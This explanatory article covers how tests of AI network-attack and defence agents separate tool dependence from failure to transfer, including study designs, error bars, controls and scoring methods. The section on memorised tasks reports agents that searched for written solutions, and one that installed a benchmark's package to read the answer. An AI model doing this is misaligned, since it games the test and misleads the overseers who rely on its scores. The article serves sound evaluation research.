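# Do AI agents depend on specific tools, and do they transfer to unfamiliar networks?

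## What it means for an agent to depend on a tool or a network

An AI agent is a system that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again, until it reaches a goal or hits a limit. In network security, attacking agents try to compromise a test network and defending agents try to protect one. Researchers, AI developers and government institutes run these tests to learn what the agents can do, and they usually report a success rate. That rate is measured with one set of tools on one network or a handful of networks, and developers have often not checked whether it would hold up with other tools or on an unfamiliar network.

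For example, an attacking agent might start in control of one staff machine on a company network of ten computers, where a firewall separates five staff machines from five servers. It has to find a marked file on one of the servers and copy it to a machine outside the company. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly this task on a simulated network called NetSecGame. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) used a similar task in which the file contains a unique string. Any account on the server can see that the file exists, but only a privileged account can read it, so an agent that produces the string must have gained privileged access.

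At the start, the agent knows very little about the network. It scans the network to find computers, called hosts, and checks which services each host runs. Services are programs that answer requests from other machines, such as websites or databases. The agent tries to take control of a server through one of these services, searches it for data, and moves the data out. These are the only five types of action NetSecGame gives an attacker. After each action, the agent receives an updated picture of what it has discovered, and the episode ends when the data is out or after 100 steps. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat this loop of action and feedback as what separates an agent from a language model that answers a prompt once. They also criticize the literature for using the word "agent" for very different systems,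 two of which need to be distinguished first.

### Trained agents and language-model agents

Some agents learn the task from scratch by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and over many repetitions settles on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. In NetSecGame, an agent earned 100 points for retrieving the file and lost one for every step. One of the trained agents practised for 1,000 episodes on each of five versions of the network. Defending agents learn the same way from different rewards. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical scheme in which the agent loses 2 points when an attacker compromises a host, loses 1 for restoring a host, and gains 0.1 for leaving things alone.

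Hicks and colleagues consider it an advantage that such an agent needs no prior human knowledge, since attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when designing a system. The same property is a weakness when the network changes, because the agent can rely only on what it learned in the training environment.

A language-model agent gets general knowledge from its training text, including a good deal about computer security, so nobody has to train it on the test network. Developers wrap the model in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. A tool is any program or function the agent can call, from a command shell to a network scanner. Ondřej and colleagues used a simple harness. At each step, it gave the model the rules, a text description of the known network, some examples of valid actions, and the model's last ten actions with their outcomes.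 Commercial harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are much more elaborate. A published score therefore measures the model and its harness together. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on realistic networks, and the top entry was "GPT-5.5 with Codex". The same model might have ranked differently in another harness.

### Where the tests happen

Most trained agents learn in a simulator, which has no real machines, only records of what each host runs and who controls it. This makes the simulator fast, which matters because the training method needs so much practice. Janisch and colleagues ran 256 copies of theirs in parallel.

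The records omit many details of a real network. In their simulator, an attack on a service works whenever the matching service is running, whereas a real service might be patched or unusually configured. Attackers cannot collect and reuse passwords, the firewall between two parts of the network blocks all traffic or none, and there is no defender. Hicks and colleagues describe further problems for defending agents. Many simulators make attacker and defender take turns, though real ones act at the same time, and many pit the defender against an attacker with a single fixed strategy. Some give the agent what workshop participants called "magic" observations, such as a plain statement that a host has been compromised, which no real monitoring system could reliably provide. An agent can do very well in a simulator by exploiting such quirks, then behave badly and unpredictably on a real network.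 Researchers call this mismatch the reality gap, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025), a review of the field, still lists it as a key obstacle to moving agents out of simulators.

An emulator is closer to a real network than a simulator is, because it runs virtual machines with real operating systems and services. It is too slow for most training, so Janisch and colleagues trained agents in the simulator and then moved them to an emulator with the same interface. The agents still worked there, which is decent evidence that the simulator's abstraction was reasonably realistic. But a wrapper translated each of the agent's abstract actions into commands for one standard attack toolkit, and the emulator offered only six services. The agent never had to operate a tool itself, so we cannot tell from this experiment how it would manage with different tools.

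Cyber ranges are larger. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US standards agency, defines a range as an interactive representation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. A range may mix real hardware with virtual parts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests language-model agents on several ranges. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack across four subnetworks and about 20 hosts, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the institute's ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. Liu and colleagues put honeypots (decoy machines) and host defences into some of their ranges.

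Range designers also usually arrange weaknesses into a chain that leads from the entry point to the goal, so an agent that succeeds has found a path the designers planted. Newer ranges omit this path. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, but both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, still compromised it in every completed run.

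The capture-the-flag (CTF) task is the smallest format and the most common for language-model agents. It is a security puzzle, borrowed from human competitions, in which the solver must recover a hidden string called the flag. CTFs are easy to grade and cover a wide range of skills, from cryptography to web security, but they mostly leave out the network. Liu and colleagues list the missing parts: discovering exposed services, gaining a first foothold, collecting internal information, and spreading from host to host. In a CTF version of the marked-file task, the agent would start with the right server and have to recover the string.

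### Four things a score may rest on

An agent that retrieves the file nine times out of ten may be good at finding files on networks in general, or its success may depend on something much narrower, such as a specific tool or a familiar network.

Testers can check whether an agent depends on **a particular tool** by taking that tool away. For example, if the agent has always mapped the network with one scanner, they can remove the scanner but leave a command shell that could do the same job more slowly. A flexible agent finds the hosts another way, while a tool-dependent agent repeats the missing command or gives up, even though the file is still reachable.

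The flexible agent keeps the tactic, meaning the purpose an action serves, whatever tool carries it out. Discovering hosts is a tactic, and a scanner is one way to do it. The distinction matters when reading an agent's logs. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) labelled every step of 1,435 CTF attempts by its phase in an attack and by its technique. They found that a command alone reveals little, because the same command may be part of real analysis in one run and may simply print an exposed flag in another. Their detector, which looked only at the command that first produced the flag, marked 28.2% of the recoveries that had a real exploit behind them and 29.0% of those that did not, so it did no better than chance.

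An agent can also depend on a **habitual tactic**. For example, an agent that has always broken in through a website may have the same tools on a new network, but there the websites are secure and the database server is badly protected. If its habit is fixed, it spends its 100 steps on the websites.

*CyBiasBench* (Lim, Ju and colleagues, 2026) found such habits in five language-model agents. The study ran each agent against three web applications with four different prompts, and sorted every request into one of ten attack families. A family is a kind of weakness to try, such as a flaw in the login process. This is a finer category than a tactic, but the pattern applies to tactics too. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro put two thirds of a session's attempts into a single family, while Claude Opus 4.5 put in about a third. A classifier that saw only the mix of families could identify the agent 65%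 of the time, against 20% for guessing. Rewording the prompt changed an agent's mix somewhat less than the agents differed from one another (0.038 against 0.054 on a standard measure of distance between distributions). Agents complied less when the prompt told them to concentrate on a family they did not favour, and the steering brought no measurable gain in success.

Gemini, the narrowest agent, had a success rate per attempt of 0.317, almost level with Claude's 0.324. Codex, also fairly narrow, came last with 0.213. On these three applications, then, the habit of favouring one family does not show in the success rate. It would lower the rate on a target where that family fails, but three applications are too few to say how often that happens.

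**Surface details of the network.** Next, suppose the administrators renumber the machines. Every host keeps its role, services and connections, but the file server has a new address. The topology, meaning which hosts and subnetworks exist and which can reach which, has not changed. A person would hardly notice, but a trained agent may have learned to attack the file server's old address, which now belongs to a printer or is unused.

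Ondřej and colleagues tested this with a held-out environment, one that developers keep out of an agent's training and tuning. They trained agents on five numberings of the same network and tested them on a sixth. One reinforcement-learning agent won every episode on the five and none on the sixth. A language-model agent, with no training on any of them, won 95% of its episodes on the sixth, so the task had not become harder. Janisch and colleagues try to stop agents from memorizing addresses by shuffling the identifiers of hosts and subnetworks at the start of each episode. An agent can still learn deeper regularities, though, such as that the valuable file is always two subnetworks away from the entry point.

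**Memory of a published task.** Finally, if the test network is public and somebody has posted a walkthrough, a language model may have been trained on it. The model can then go straight to the right server, or recite the string it is meant to find without touching the network. It can no longer do either if someone moves the file containing the string and changes the string.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) distinguishes solutions the model memorised during training from solutions the agent looks up during the test. To test for memory, it compared a well-known public collection of CTF tasks with five live competitions with new puzzles. Agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones, but the live puzzles may have been harder, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to memory. A cleaner comparison used only the old tasks. Telling the agent to rely on its own reasoning, and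 not on anything it already knew about the task, lowered its success rate from 13.6% to 9.7%, although the instruction could also have discouraged it from using legitimate knowledge. The evidence for lookup is direct. With web search, one agent's score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or find a written solution. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer from it.

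The models in that study (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were already old when it appeared. With newer models, Milner and colleagues found little outright recitation. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning rather than in the target's output, human reviewers attributed nine to memory and 115 to calculation. That count would miss an agent that remembers the method and then carries it out correctly, because this would look the same as skill in the log.

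### Why the difference matters

Someone who wants to use a defending agent needs to know how well it will do on their own network, which is not the one used in the test. If the agent's score depends on the numbering or layout of the training network, the score overstates how well the agent will do on theirs. Janisch and colleagues criticized the common practice of training and testing on the same fixed network for this reason in 2023. That practice measures how quickly an agent learns one route through one network, but real attackers and defenders rarely get to rehearse on the network they will attack or defend.

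Scores can also be too low, because an agent that fails with a poor harness may succeed with a good one. For people who worry about attacks, this is the more dangerous error. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) compares published results on three CTF collections and concludes that, in all three, putting a model into an agent harness raised scores more than moving to the next generation of model did. That compares a harness with no harness, so it is weaker evidence about the gain from replacing a decent toolkit with a better one. Testers have started to measure the effects of the set-up. In the joint exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 40 CTF tasks and varied one setting at a time.

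In its July 2026 comparison, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, and it presented that lag as time for defenders to prepare. It said its set-up probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly, because the testers had made no special effort to get the best out of them. Attackers who do make that effort would leave defenders with less time than AISI estimated.

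## How a test separates tool dependence from failure to transfer

Suppose an agent does well on its usual network with its usual tools. A tester then moves it to an unfamiliar network and takes away its scanner, and it fails most of the time. The cause may be the missing scanner, the unfamiliar network, or the two together. To find out, the tester needs four success rates, measured on each network with and without the scanner.

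### The two-by-two design

The agent pursues the same goal on a familiar network and on a new one. On each, it has all its tools in some runs and only some of them in others. For a trained agent, a familiar network is one it practised on. A language-model agent has usually had no such practice, so "familiar" has to mean a network that developers used to adjust its prompts and harness, or a published one that its training text may have described.

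The following example uses invented numbers. The agent has to retrieve the marked file. The reduced set of tools includes the command shell but not the network scanner.

| | Full tools | Reduced tools | Tool dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar network | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| New network | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Generalisation gap | 20 points | 52 points | Interaction: 32 points |

The three measures are all differences of success rates:

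- Tool dependence = success with full tools − success with reduced tools, on the same network.
- Generalisation gap = success on the familiar network − success on the new one, with the same tools.
- Interaction = tool dependence on the new network − tool dependence on the familiar one.

The interaction comes out the same whether one subtracts the tool losses (40 − 8) or the gaps (52 − 20).

Comparing only the 80% with the 20% would show a 60-point fall but not explain it. The other two cells show that the agent loses 8 points without the scanner on its home network, and 20 points on the new network with every tool. The remaining 32 points are lost only when both changes happen together.

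Memorization could produce this pattern. If the agent has memorized where the hosts are on the familiar network, it hardly needs a scanner there. On the new network it has to find them, and it does that poorly with other tools. Its low tool dependence on the familiar network would then be a sign of memorization, and a tester who removed tools only there would wrongly conclude that the agent works well with whatever tools it has.

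If removing the scanner lowered the score by 40 points on both networks, the interaction would be zero, and the agent would depend on the scanner regardless of network. If moving to the unfamiliar network lowered the score by 40 points with either set of tools, the scanner would have little to do with the drop. A negative interaction, where the scanner matters more on the familiar network, may mean that the agent learned a routine with the scanner that works only on that network.

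The familiar network with full tools also shows whether the agent learned the task. If the agent fails there, testing it on an unfamiliar network shows little about transfer, which is why Ondřej and colleagues also tested their agents on a network the agents had seen.

### How many runs, and on how many networks

Each success rate comes from a limited number of runs, so luck moves it up or down. The standard error is the typical size of that movement. For a success rate p over n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), one of several formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for tests of language models. With 50 runs, the 80% in the first cell has a standard error of about 6 points. The interaction combines four such rates, and the squares of their errors add up:

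√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 50] ≈ 0.12

So the interaction is 32 points, with a standard error of about 12 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 56 points. The agent very probably needs the scanner more on the new network, but the difference could be modest or very large. The 8-point loss from removing the scanner on the familiar network has a standard error of 8.5 points and could easily be zero. Reducing the standard error of the interaction to 5 points would take about 300 runs per cell, which is a lot when each run is a long attack on a cyber range.

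More runs on the same network also don't reduce a second source of error, which is variation between networks. Suppose the agent makes 500 attempts on the new network and succeeds in 60% of them. The standard error is now about 2 percentage points, but only for that network. On the next one, the firewall may leave fewer routes to the file server, or the server may run a service the agent handles badly. The 500 runs don't measure how much such differences affect the success rate.

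NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guidance, makes the same distinction for question-and-answer tests. Benchmark accuracy is the score on the test's questions, and generalized accuracy is the score across the larger population of similar questions. To predict success on a network outside the test, the tester has to estimate generalized accuracy, which requires sampling networks as well as runs.

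If a test covers N networks with K runs on each, the squared standard error of the average success rate is (B + W/K)/N. Here B is the variance of the true success rate from network to network, and W is the average variance between runs on the same network. Raising K shrinks only the second term. To continue with invented numbers, suppose the success rate averages 60% across new networks, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A tester can spend 500 runs in several ways:

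| Networks | Runs on each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20 points |
| 20 | 25 | 5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3 points |

Even if the average success rate across networks were known exactly, it would poorly predict the rate on a new network, which typically differs from the average by about 20 percentage points.

Programming tests suggest that results often vary more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues gave 16 models 99 coding problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Treating every run as an independent trial made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been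 for predicting performance on new problems.

Those were single answers, but luck can affect a long attack more, so repeated runs may be more useful on networks. A small pilot can show whether they are. Zhou and colleagues recommend using two or three runs per problem to estimate both kinds of variance and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

Testers can measure the tool loss more precisely with the same networks by using both sets of tools on each one. A hard network lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the effect of its difficulty. If the two scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across networks, this pairing halves the variance of the difference. The tester calculates one tool loss per network and uses the spread of those losses to calculate the standard error. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent would be a mistake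 because it can understate the standard error. In one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

In reinforcement learning, the same training procedure can also produce a good agent or a bad one depending on the random numbers it starts with. Hicks and colleagues therefore call for several independent training runs. With only one run, the test measures a particular trained agent and provides little evidence about the method.

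Finally, twenty networks from one generator share its assumptions about firewalls, services and where valuable files sit. Testing an agent on them can show how it copes with similar networks, but a hospital's network may be too different for the results to apply.

### Controls

The comparison works only if nothing else of importance changes between the cells.

First, the goal must still be reachable after a tool is removed. If removing the scanner also removes the only way to find the file server, every agent fails, and the tester mistakes an impossible task for tool dependence. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends an automatic solver, a program that completes the task to show that the set-up works. For tool removal, the solver has to use only the reduced tools, keep to the agent's step limit, and succeed on both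 networks. It should also start with no more information than the agent has. A solver that is given the server's address can show that the server is vulnerable, but not that an agent could find it.

The agent also needs an equal budget of steps, time and computation in every cell, or the effect of extra attempts may be mistaken for the benefit of a tool. Equal budgets can still mislead, because working through a shell takes more steps than running a scanner. Under a 100-step limit, an agent that would have retrieved the file at step 130 counts as a failure. Recording success at several limits shows whether the agent lacked the ability or only needed more steps. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reports success at several limits for an agent that translates mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The agent had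 solved nearly half the benchmark after eight steps but kept gaining substantially until about the fourteenth, so a limit of eight would have understated its ability.

A random baseline, an agent that picks among the valid actions by chance, shows how much of a score requires no skill. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a random agent is likely to have a generalisation gap of zero, so a small gap is not enough to show that an agent's skill transfers. If the random agent does much worse on the new network, that network is probably harder in itself, and the trained agent's gap partly reflects the difference in difficulty. If the random agent fails on both networks, the tester can train a second agent with the networks swapped and check whether it also does worse on the one it wasn't trained on.

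An agent that does nothing is another useful baseline, especially for defence. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the benchmark counted an empty reply as a correct refusal.

Developers must not tune on the held-out networks. If they adjust the prompt until the score there rises, those networks have become familiar, and the gap shrinks although the agent may be no better on any other network. NIST guards against a similar problem by keeping test data from developers in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Some agents practise on the new network by design. One agent that Ondřej and colleagues tested had 150 practice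 episodes there before its score counted. They list such advantages in a table so that readers do not compare it directly with agents that had none.

Floor and ceiling effects can hide a loss. If an agent succeeds in only 5% of runs with full tools, removing a tool can lower its success rate by at most 5 percentage points. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and it never solved 83 of them, so those tasks could hardly reveal a loss from any change. A pilot can identify networks where the agent sometimes succeeds, but the tester should measure the baseline on them again, because the agent's success on some of them in the pilot will have been luck.

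Removing tools can by itself lower an agent's score to near zero, which hides any failure to transfer. In *BrickBench* (2026), a test of designing brick models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna consistently produced valid assemblies with the benchmark's tools. Without them, only 40% of Astra's assemblies and fewer than 1% of Luna's were valid. If testers then gave Luna an unfamiliar kind of design task, its score could barely fall further, so its generalisation gap without tools would be close to zero however badly it transferred.

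A very easy home network can also mask tool dependence, which might be partly why the loss at home in the worked example is only 8 points. One way to check is to compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Removing the scanner divides the odds by 1.6 at home (from 4 to about 2.6) and by 6 on the new network (from 1.5 to 0.25), so the interaction in this example is not merely a result of measuring in percentage points.

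### Blocking a tactic

An agent that loses a tool can still pursue the same purpose in other ways, which it can't do when a tactic is blocked. On the earlier example network, which has secure websites and a weak database server, an agent that switches tools easily would manage without its scanner but still fail if it always attacked the websites.

If an agent has only one tool for a purpose, taking that tool away also blocks the tactic. The agent's failure may then show only that the tactic was necessary.

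A tester removes a tool by editing the harness, which leaves the network unchanged. Blocking a tactic usually means changing the network, with a patch or a firewall rule, so the tester has to prove again that the goal is reachable. In NetSecGame, the firewall lets staff machines connect to only three of the five servers, but the servers can connect to each other freely. Blocking access to one of those three servers leaves at most two ways in, and blocking access to all three makes the file unreachable from where the agent starts.

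The tester could instead forbid the tactic in the instructions and leave the network unchanged. The checker would then have to examine the agent's actions as well as the outcome, because otherwise it would credit an agent that retrieved the file by the forbidden method. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes this problem for restrictions on method in general. Instructions are also unreliable, since Lim and colleagues found that agents complied less when a prompt steered them away from the attacks they favoured.

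### One change at a time, or many

Networks differ in addresses, size, layout, services and defences. A tester who changes only one of these knows what caused a drop in performance. Ondřej and colleagues changed only the addresses for this reason. The national AI institutes also varied one setting at a time in their joint exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents that exercise as a study of testing methods more than of model capabilities.

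Even a well-controlled test that changes only one thing needs repeated runs. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 24 everyday and office tasks, once with the right information from the start and once with a correction partway through. Of the 360 pairs of runs, 52 went from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. The success rate fell by about 9 percentage points, but one run per condition is too few to tell which of the 72 reversals were caused by the correction and which by chance.

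A tester who makes only one change at a time can also miss the effect of combining changes. In the worked example, removing the scanner at home causes a loss of 8 points, and moving the agent with all its tools causes a loss of 20. Adding those losses gives a prediction of 52% for both changes together, but the true figure is 20%.

In the Lean study, Zhang and colleagues gave their agent every combination of three tools: a compiler that checks its work, a search tool for looking up definitions, and a specialized model that drafts translations. On 400 statements, search added 12.4 points when the agent had no compiler and 1.2 points when it had one. The compiler's error messages probably supply much of what search would have found, since both tools draw on the same library. If the researchers had only removed search from the full toolkit, they would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

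Only the list of tools changed while the instructions stayed the same, so better wording cannot explain the result. The "no tools" condition is less directly comparable because it used a single answer from the model instead of a loop of actions. But the comparison that avoids this condition still gives search 11.5 points without the compiler.

Testing every combination soon takes many runs, since four factors with two settings each already make 16 cells. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) ran eight of its 16, chosen to keep the effect of each component separate from the effects of pairs. However, a half-sized design of this kind mixes the effects of different pairs with one another, so it is a poor choice for a tester mainly interested in one particular pair, tools and network.

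Many tests change several things at once. A program may generate whole networks from a random seed, which is closer to practice because a real network usually differs from the training network in more than one way. When the agent fails, however, the tester cannot easily tell whether the size, the layout or the services were responsible. Replacing an entire harness creates the same problem. *MedicalHarness* (2026) treats prompts, tool formats, retries and stopping rules as parts of the harness, so all of them can change together. In *RIFT* (2026), where coding agents rebuild simulated worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 39.71 to 43.82 in Claude Code's harness. That harness combined structured tools with frequent checks, so the comparison does not show how much the tools contributed.

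A tester with enough time can do both. The tester first runs the agent on varied networks to see whether its performance drops enough to need explaining. To narrow down the cause, the tester can then start from the networks where the agent failed and change one thing at a time.

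## Scoring actions against goals, and where the scores mislead

The examples so far have counted each run as a success or a failure, which hides most of what the agent did. Two agents that fail without their scanner get the same score, even if one was a step away from copying the file out and the other never found a server. To tell the two apart, testers have to score the actions each agent took during the run.

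In a hypothetical run, an agent has to retrieve a marked file on an unfamiliar network in at most 100 steps, with a command shell but no scanner. Its instructions put the payroll server off limits.

| Steps | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | Looks for hosts through the shell | Finds three servers |
| 13–18 | Checks which services they run | Finds a website and a database |
| 19–48 | Tries to break in through the website | Fails every time |
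| 49–54 | Tries the database server | Gains control of it |
| 55–59 | Tries to get into the payroll server | Fails |
| 60–66 | Searches the database server | Finds the marked file |
| 67–100 | Tries to copy the file out | Fails until the steps run out |

Five scoring methods, from the least detailed to the most, give this run very different results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final success | 0 |
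| Checkpoints | 4 of 5 |
| Reward per step | −100 |
| Judgement by a language model | 0.60 out of 1 |
| Types of action | 12% finding hosts, 6% checking services, 41% breaking in, 7% searching for data, 34% moving data out |

### Final success and checkpoints

To score final success, a program checks whether the file has reached the outside machine. It hasn't, so the score is 0. The check is easy to run and works the same way whatever tools the agent used, so it is a good basis for comparing toolkits. It is much less useful on a task so hard that every agent scores 0.

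Checkpoints give partial credit for intermediate states. The five here are finding the servers, identifying their services, controlling the server that holds the file, finding the file, and copying it out. The agent reached the first four, but the last may be harder than the other four together, so four out of five doesn't mean the agent got 80% of the way to the goal. Difficulty can also vary between networks, so a fall from four checkpoints on one network to two on another may only mean that the early checkpoints on the second network are harder.

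*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark built around partial credit. Each challenge gives the agent an attacking machine with a terminal and connects it to a target machine. In early tests, no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so measuring only final success would have provided almost no information.

The researchers drew the checkpoints from public write-ups, in which people explain how they solved a challenge. They broke each one into a sequence of observable states, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. An agent gets credit for reaching a state, whatever tool it used. This rule is necessary for testing tool dependence, because it lets an agent that finds the hosts through a shell score as well as one that finds them with a scanner.

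A person reading a run's record to decide which checkpoints it reached needed several hours at first and a little under an hour with practice. DeepRed therefore uses two language models, one to summarise the record and one to compare the summary with the checkpoints.

To validate these automatic labels, four people labelled 60 runs by hand, with two people on each run. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The people averaged 0.78 with one another, and the best pair of models, one summarising and one judging, averaged 0.72 with the people. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, all four judges agreed with the people less often than chance would predict. The researchers explain that a weak summary can erase or distort the evidence before the judge sees it.

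The 0.72 is probably a little high, because it was the best result from the twelve pairs of models the researchers tried on these runs. The runs also came from only three agents, two of which were among the ten in the final comparison. In that comparison, GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints on average and the weakest model reached 5%. The researchers had excluded expensive models, so these figures don't describe the strongest agents.

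### Reward per step

A reward adds up points over the run. NetSecGame's scheme gives 100 points for the file and subtracts one per step, so the example run scores −100, the same as an agent that did nothing for 100 steps. The reward separates successful runs better, since retrieving the file at step 40 earns 60 points and at step 90 earns 10.

The designer chooses how to weight success against speed, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for a win and loses 1 point per step, and failed episodes run for the full 100 steps. An agent that wins 60% of its episodes, taking 50 steps each time, averages −10. One that wins only 50%, but in 10 steps, averages −5. Someone who cares mostly about how often the attack works would pick the wrong agent from the rewards alone, so testers should report the success rate as well.

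Rewards for defenders can also mislead. In the scheme from Hicks and colleagues, a hundred quiet steps at 0.1 points each offset five compromised hosts at −2 each, though the organisation may be much worse off. Some tests instead score defenders by whether the network can still do its job.

Designers can also add rewards for intermediate states, such as taking control of a server. The total then resembles a checkpoint score. But a trained agent also learns from these rewards, so it may end up collecting the intermediate points and never going after the file.

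### Judgement by a language model

A language model can read the record and assess the quality of the agent's work. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge, CTFJudge, that compares an agent's steps with a human solution. It summarises an expert's write-up step by step, including the reason for each decision, and summarises the agent's record too. It then scores the agent on six factors: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), attack method, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability.

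The CTF Competency Index is the weighted average of these scores:

CCI = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

Each F is a factor score between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Shao and colleagues weighted all six factors equally. If the judge gave the example run 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, in the order above, the index would be 3.6/6 = 0.60. The 0.2 for efficiency would reflect the 30 failed attempts on the website and the 34 failed attempts to copy the file out.

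Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 of 50 CTF tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, yet Pro had the higher average index. Shao and colleagues conclude that Pro reasoned in a more structured and human-like way. That may be true, but the index can't establish it. The judge had only one write-up per task, so Flash may have scored lower because it worked clumsily or because it took good routes that differed from the write-up. This ambiguity is a serious problem for tests of flexibility, because an agent that has lost its usual tool often has to leave the standard route.

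The index is more useful for locating failures. Reconnaissance and understanding of the vulnerability scored about the same in successful and failed runs, while attack method, efficiency and adaptability scored much lower in failed runs. This suggests that the agents failed mainly in carrying out the attack. However, when CTFJudge classified the causes of failure directly, the most common was a gap in knowledge. The record it graded also showed whether the agent had found the flag, which may have influenced its scores. The main results include no comparison with human graders, so the index has weaker support than DeepRed's labels.

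### Types of action over time

The most detailed method keeps track of when the agent did what. Testers sort every action by type and calculate, for each step, how common each type is among the episodes that are still running:

p_k(t) = N_k(t) / N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of episodes still running at step t, and N_k(t) is the number of those in which the action at step t is of type k. In a single run, the share is 1 for the type of action the agent takes at that step and 0 for every other type, so the method needs many runs. The percentages in the table above are totals over one run and don't show when the actions occurred.

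Suppose a tester runs 50 episodes. Twenty are still running at step 60, and in 15 of those the agent is trying to break in. The share of running episodes with a break-in attempt is 15/20, or 75%. Dividing by all 50 would give 30%, which would make it look as if the agent had mostly stopped trying to break in, when most episodes had ended.

The episodes still running at step 60 are also only those in which the agent hasn't succeeded yet. If break-in attempts become more common late on, it may be because only the difficult runs are left, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Testers can correct for most of this problem by plotting successful and failed runs separately and showing how many are still running at each step.

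The curves can show how an agent reacts to a change. If the tester removes the scanner and the agent still spends as much of its early effort on finding hosts, it has kept the tactic and switched tools. If it goes straight to attacking addresses it hasn't checked, it is probably repeating a memorized sequence of steps. But the curves don't show whether the actions achieved anything, because twelve steps of looking for hosts count the same whether they find three servers or none.

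A different curve on a new network doesn't necessarily mean that an agent failed to transfer. Milner and colleagues sorted CTF runs by whether the agent moved steadily towards the later phases of an attack, moved forward with some backtracking, or made no net progress. The pattern depended about three times as strongly on the category of task, or on the collection it came from, as on the model. The agents spent 52% of their steps on reconnaissance and 15% on exploiting a weakness. Almost any competent agent would spend a larger share on reconnaissance in a network with more hosts to find.

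### Scores for tool choice

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework called Goal-Plan-Action, in which a language model assigns seven scores to different parts of an agent's work. Among them, Tool Selection measures whether the agent picked the most appropriate available tool for each part of the task, and Tool Calling measures whether it gave the tool valid inputs and interpreted the output correctly.

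The selection and calling scores can help explain why an agent does worse after a tool change. If the agent picks the new scanner but keeps giving it the old scanner's options, its selection is good but its calling is poor, and clearer documentation may solve the problem. If it never picks the new scanner, documenting the options won't help much.

Jia and colleagues tested their judges on research, coding and data-analysis agents, so we don't know how well the judges work on network attacks. On the research tasks, the specialised judges together found 95% of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general judge found at most 55%. These figures don't count false alarms, so a judge could score well by flagging almost everything. Agreement with people's assessments was lower, at about 73%.

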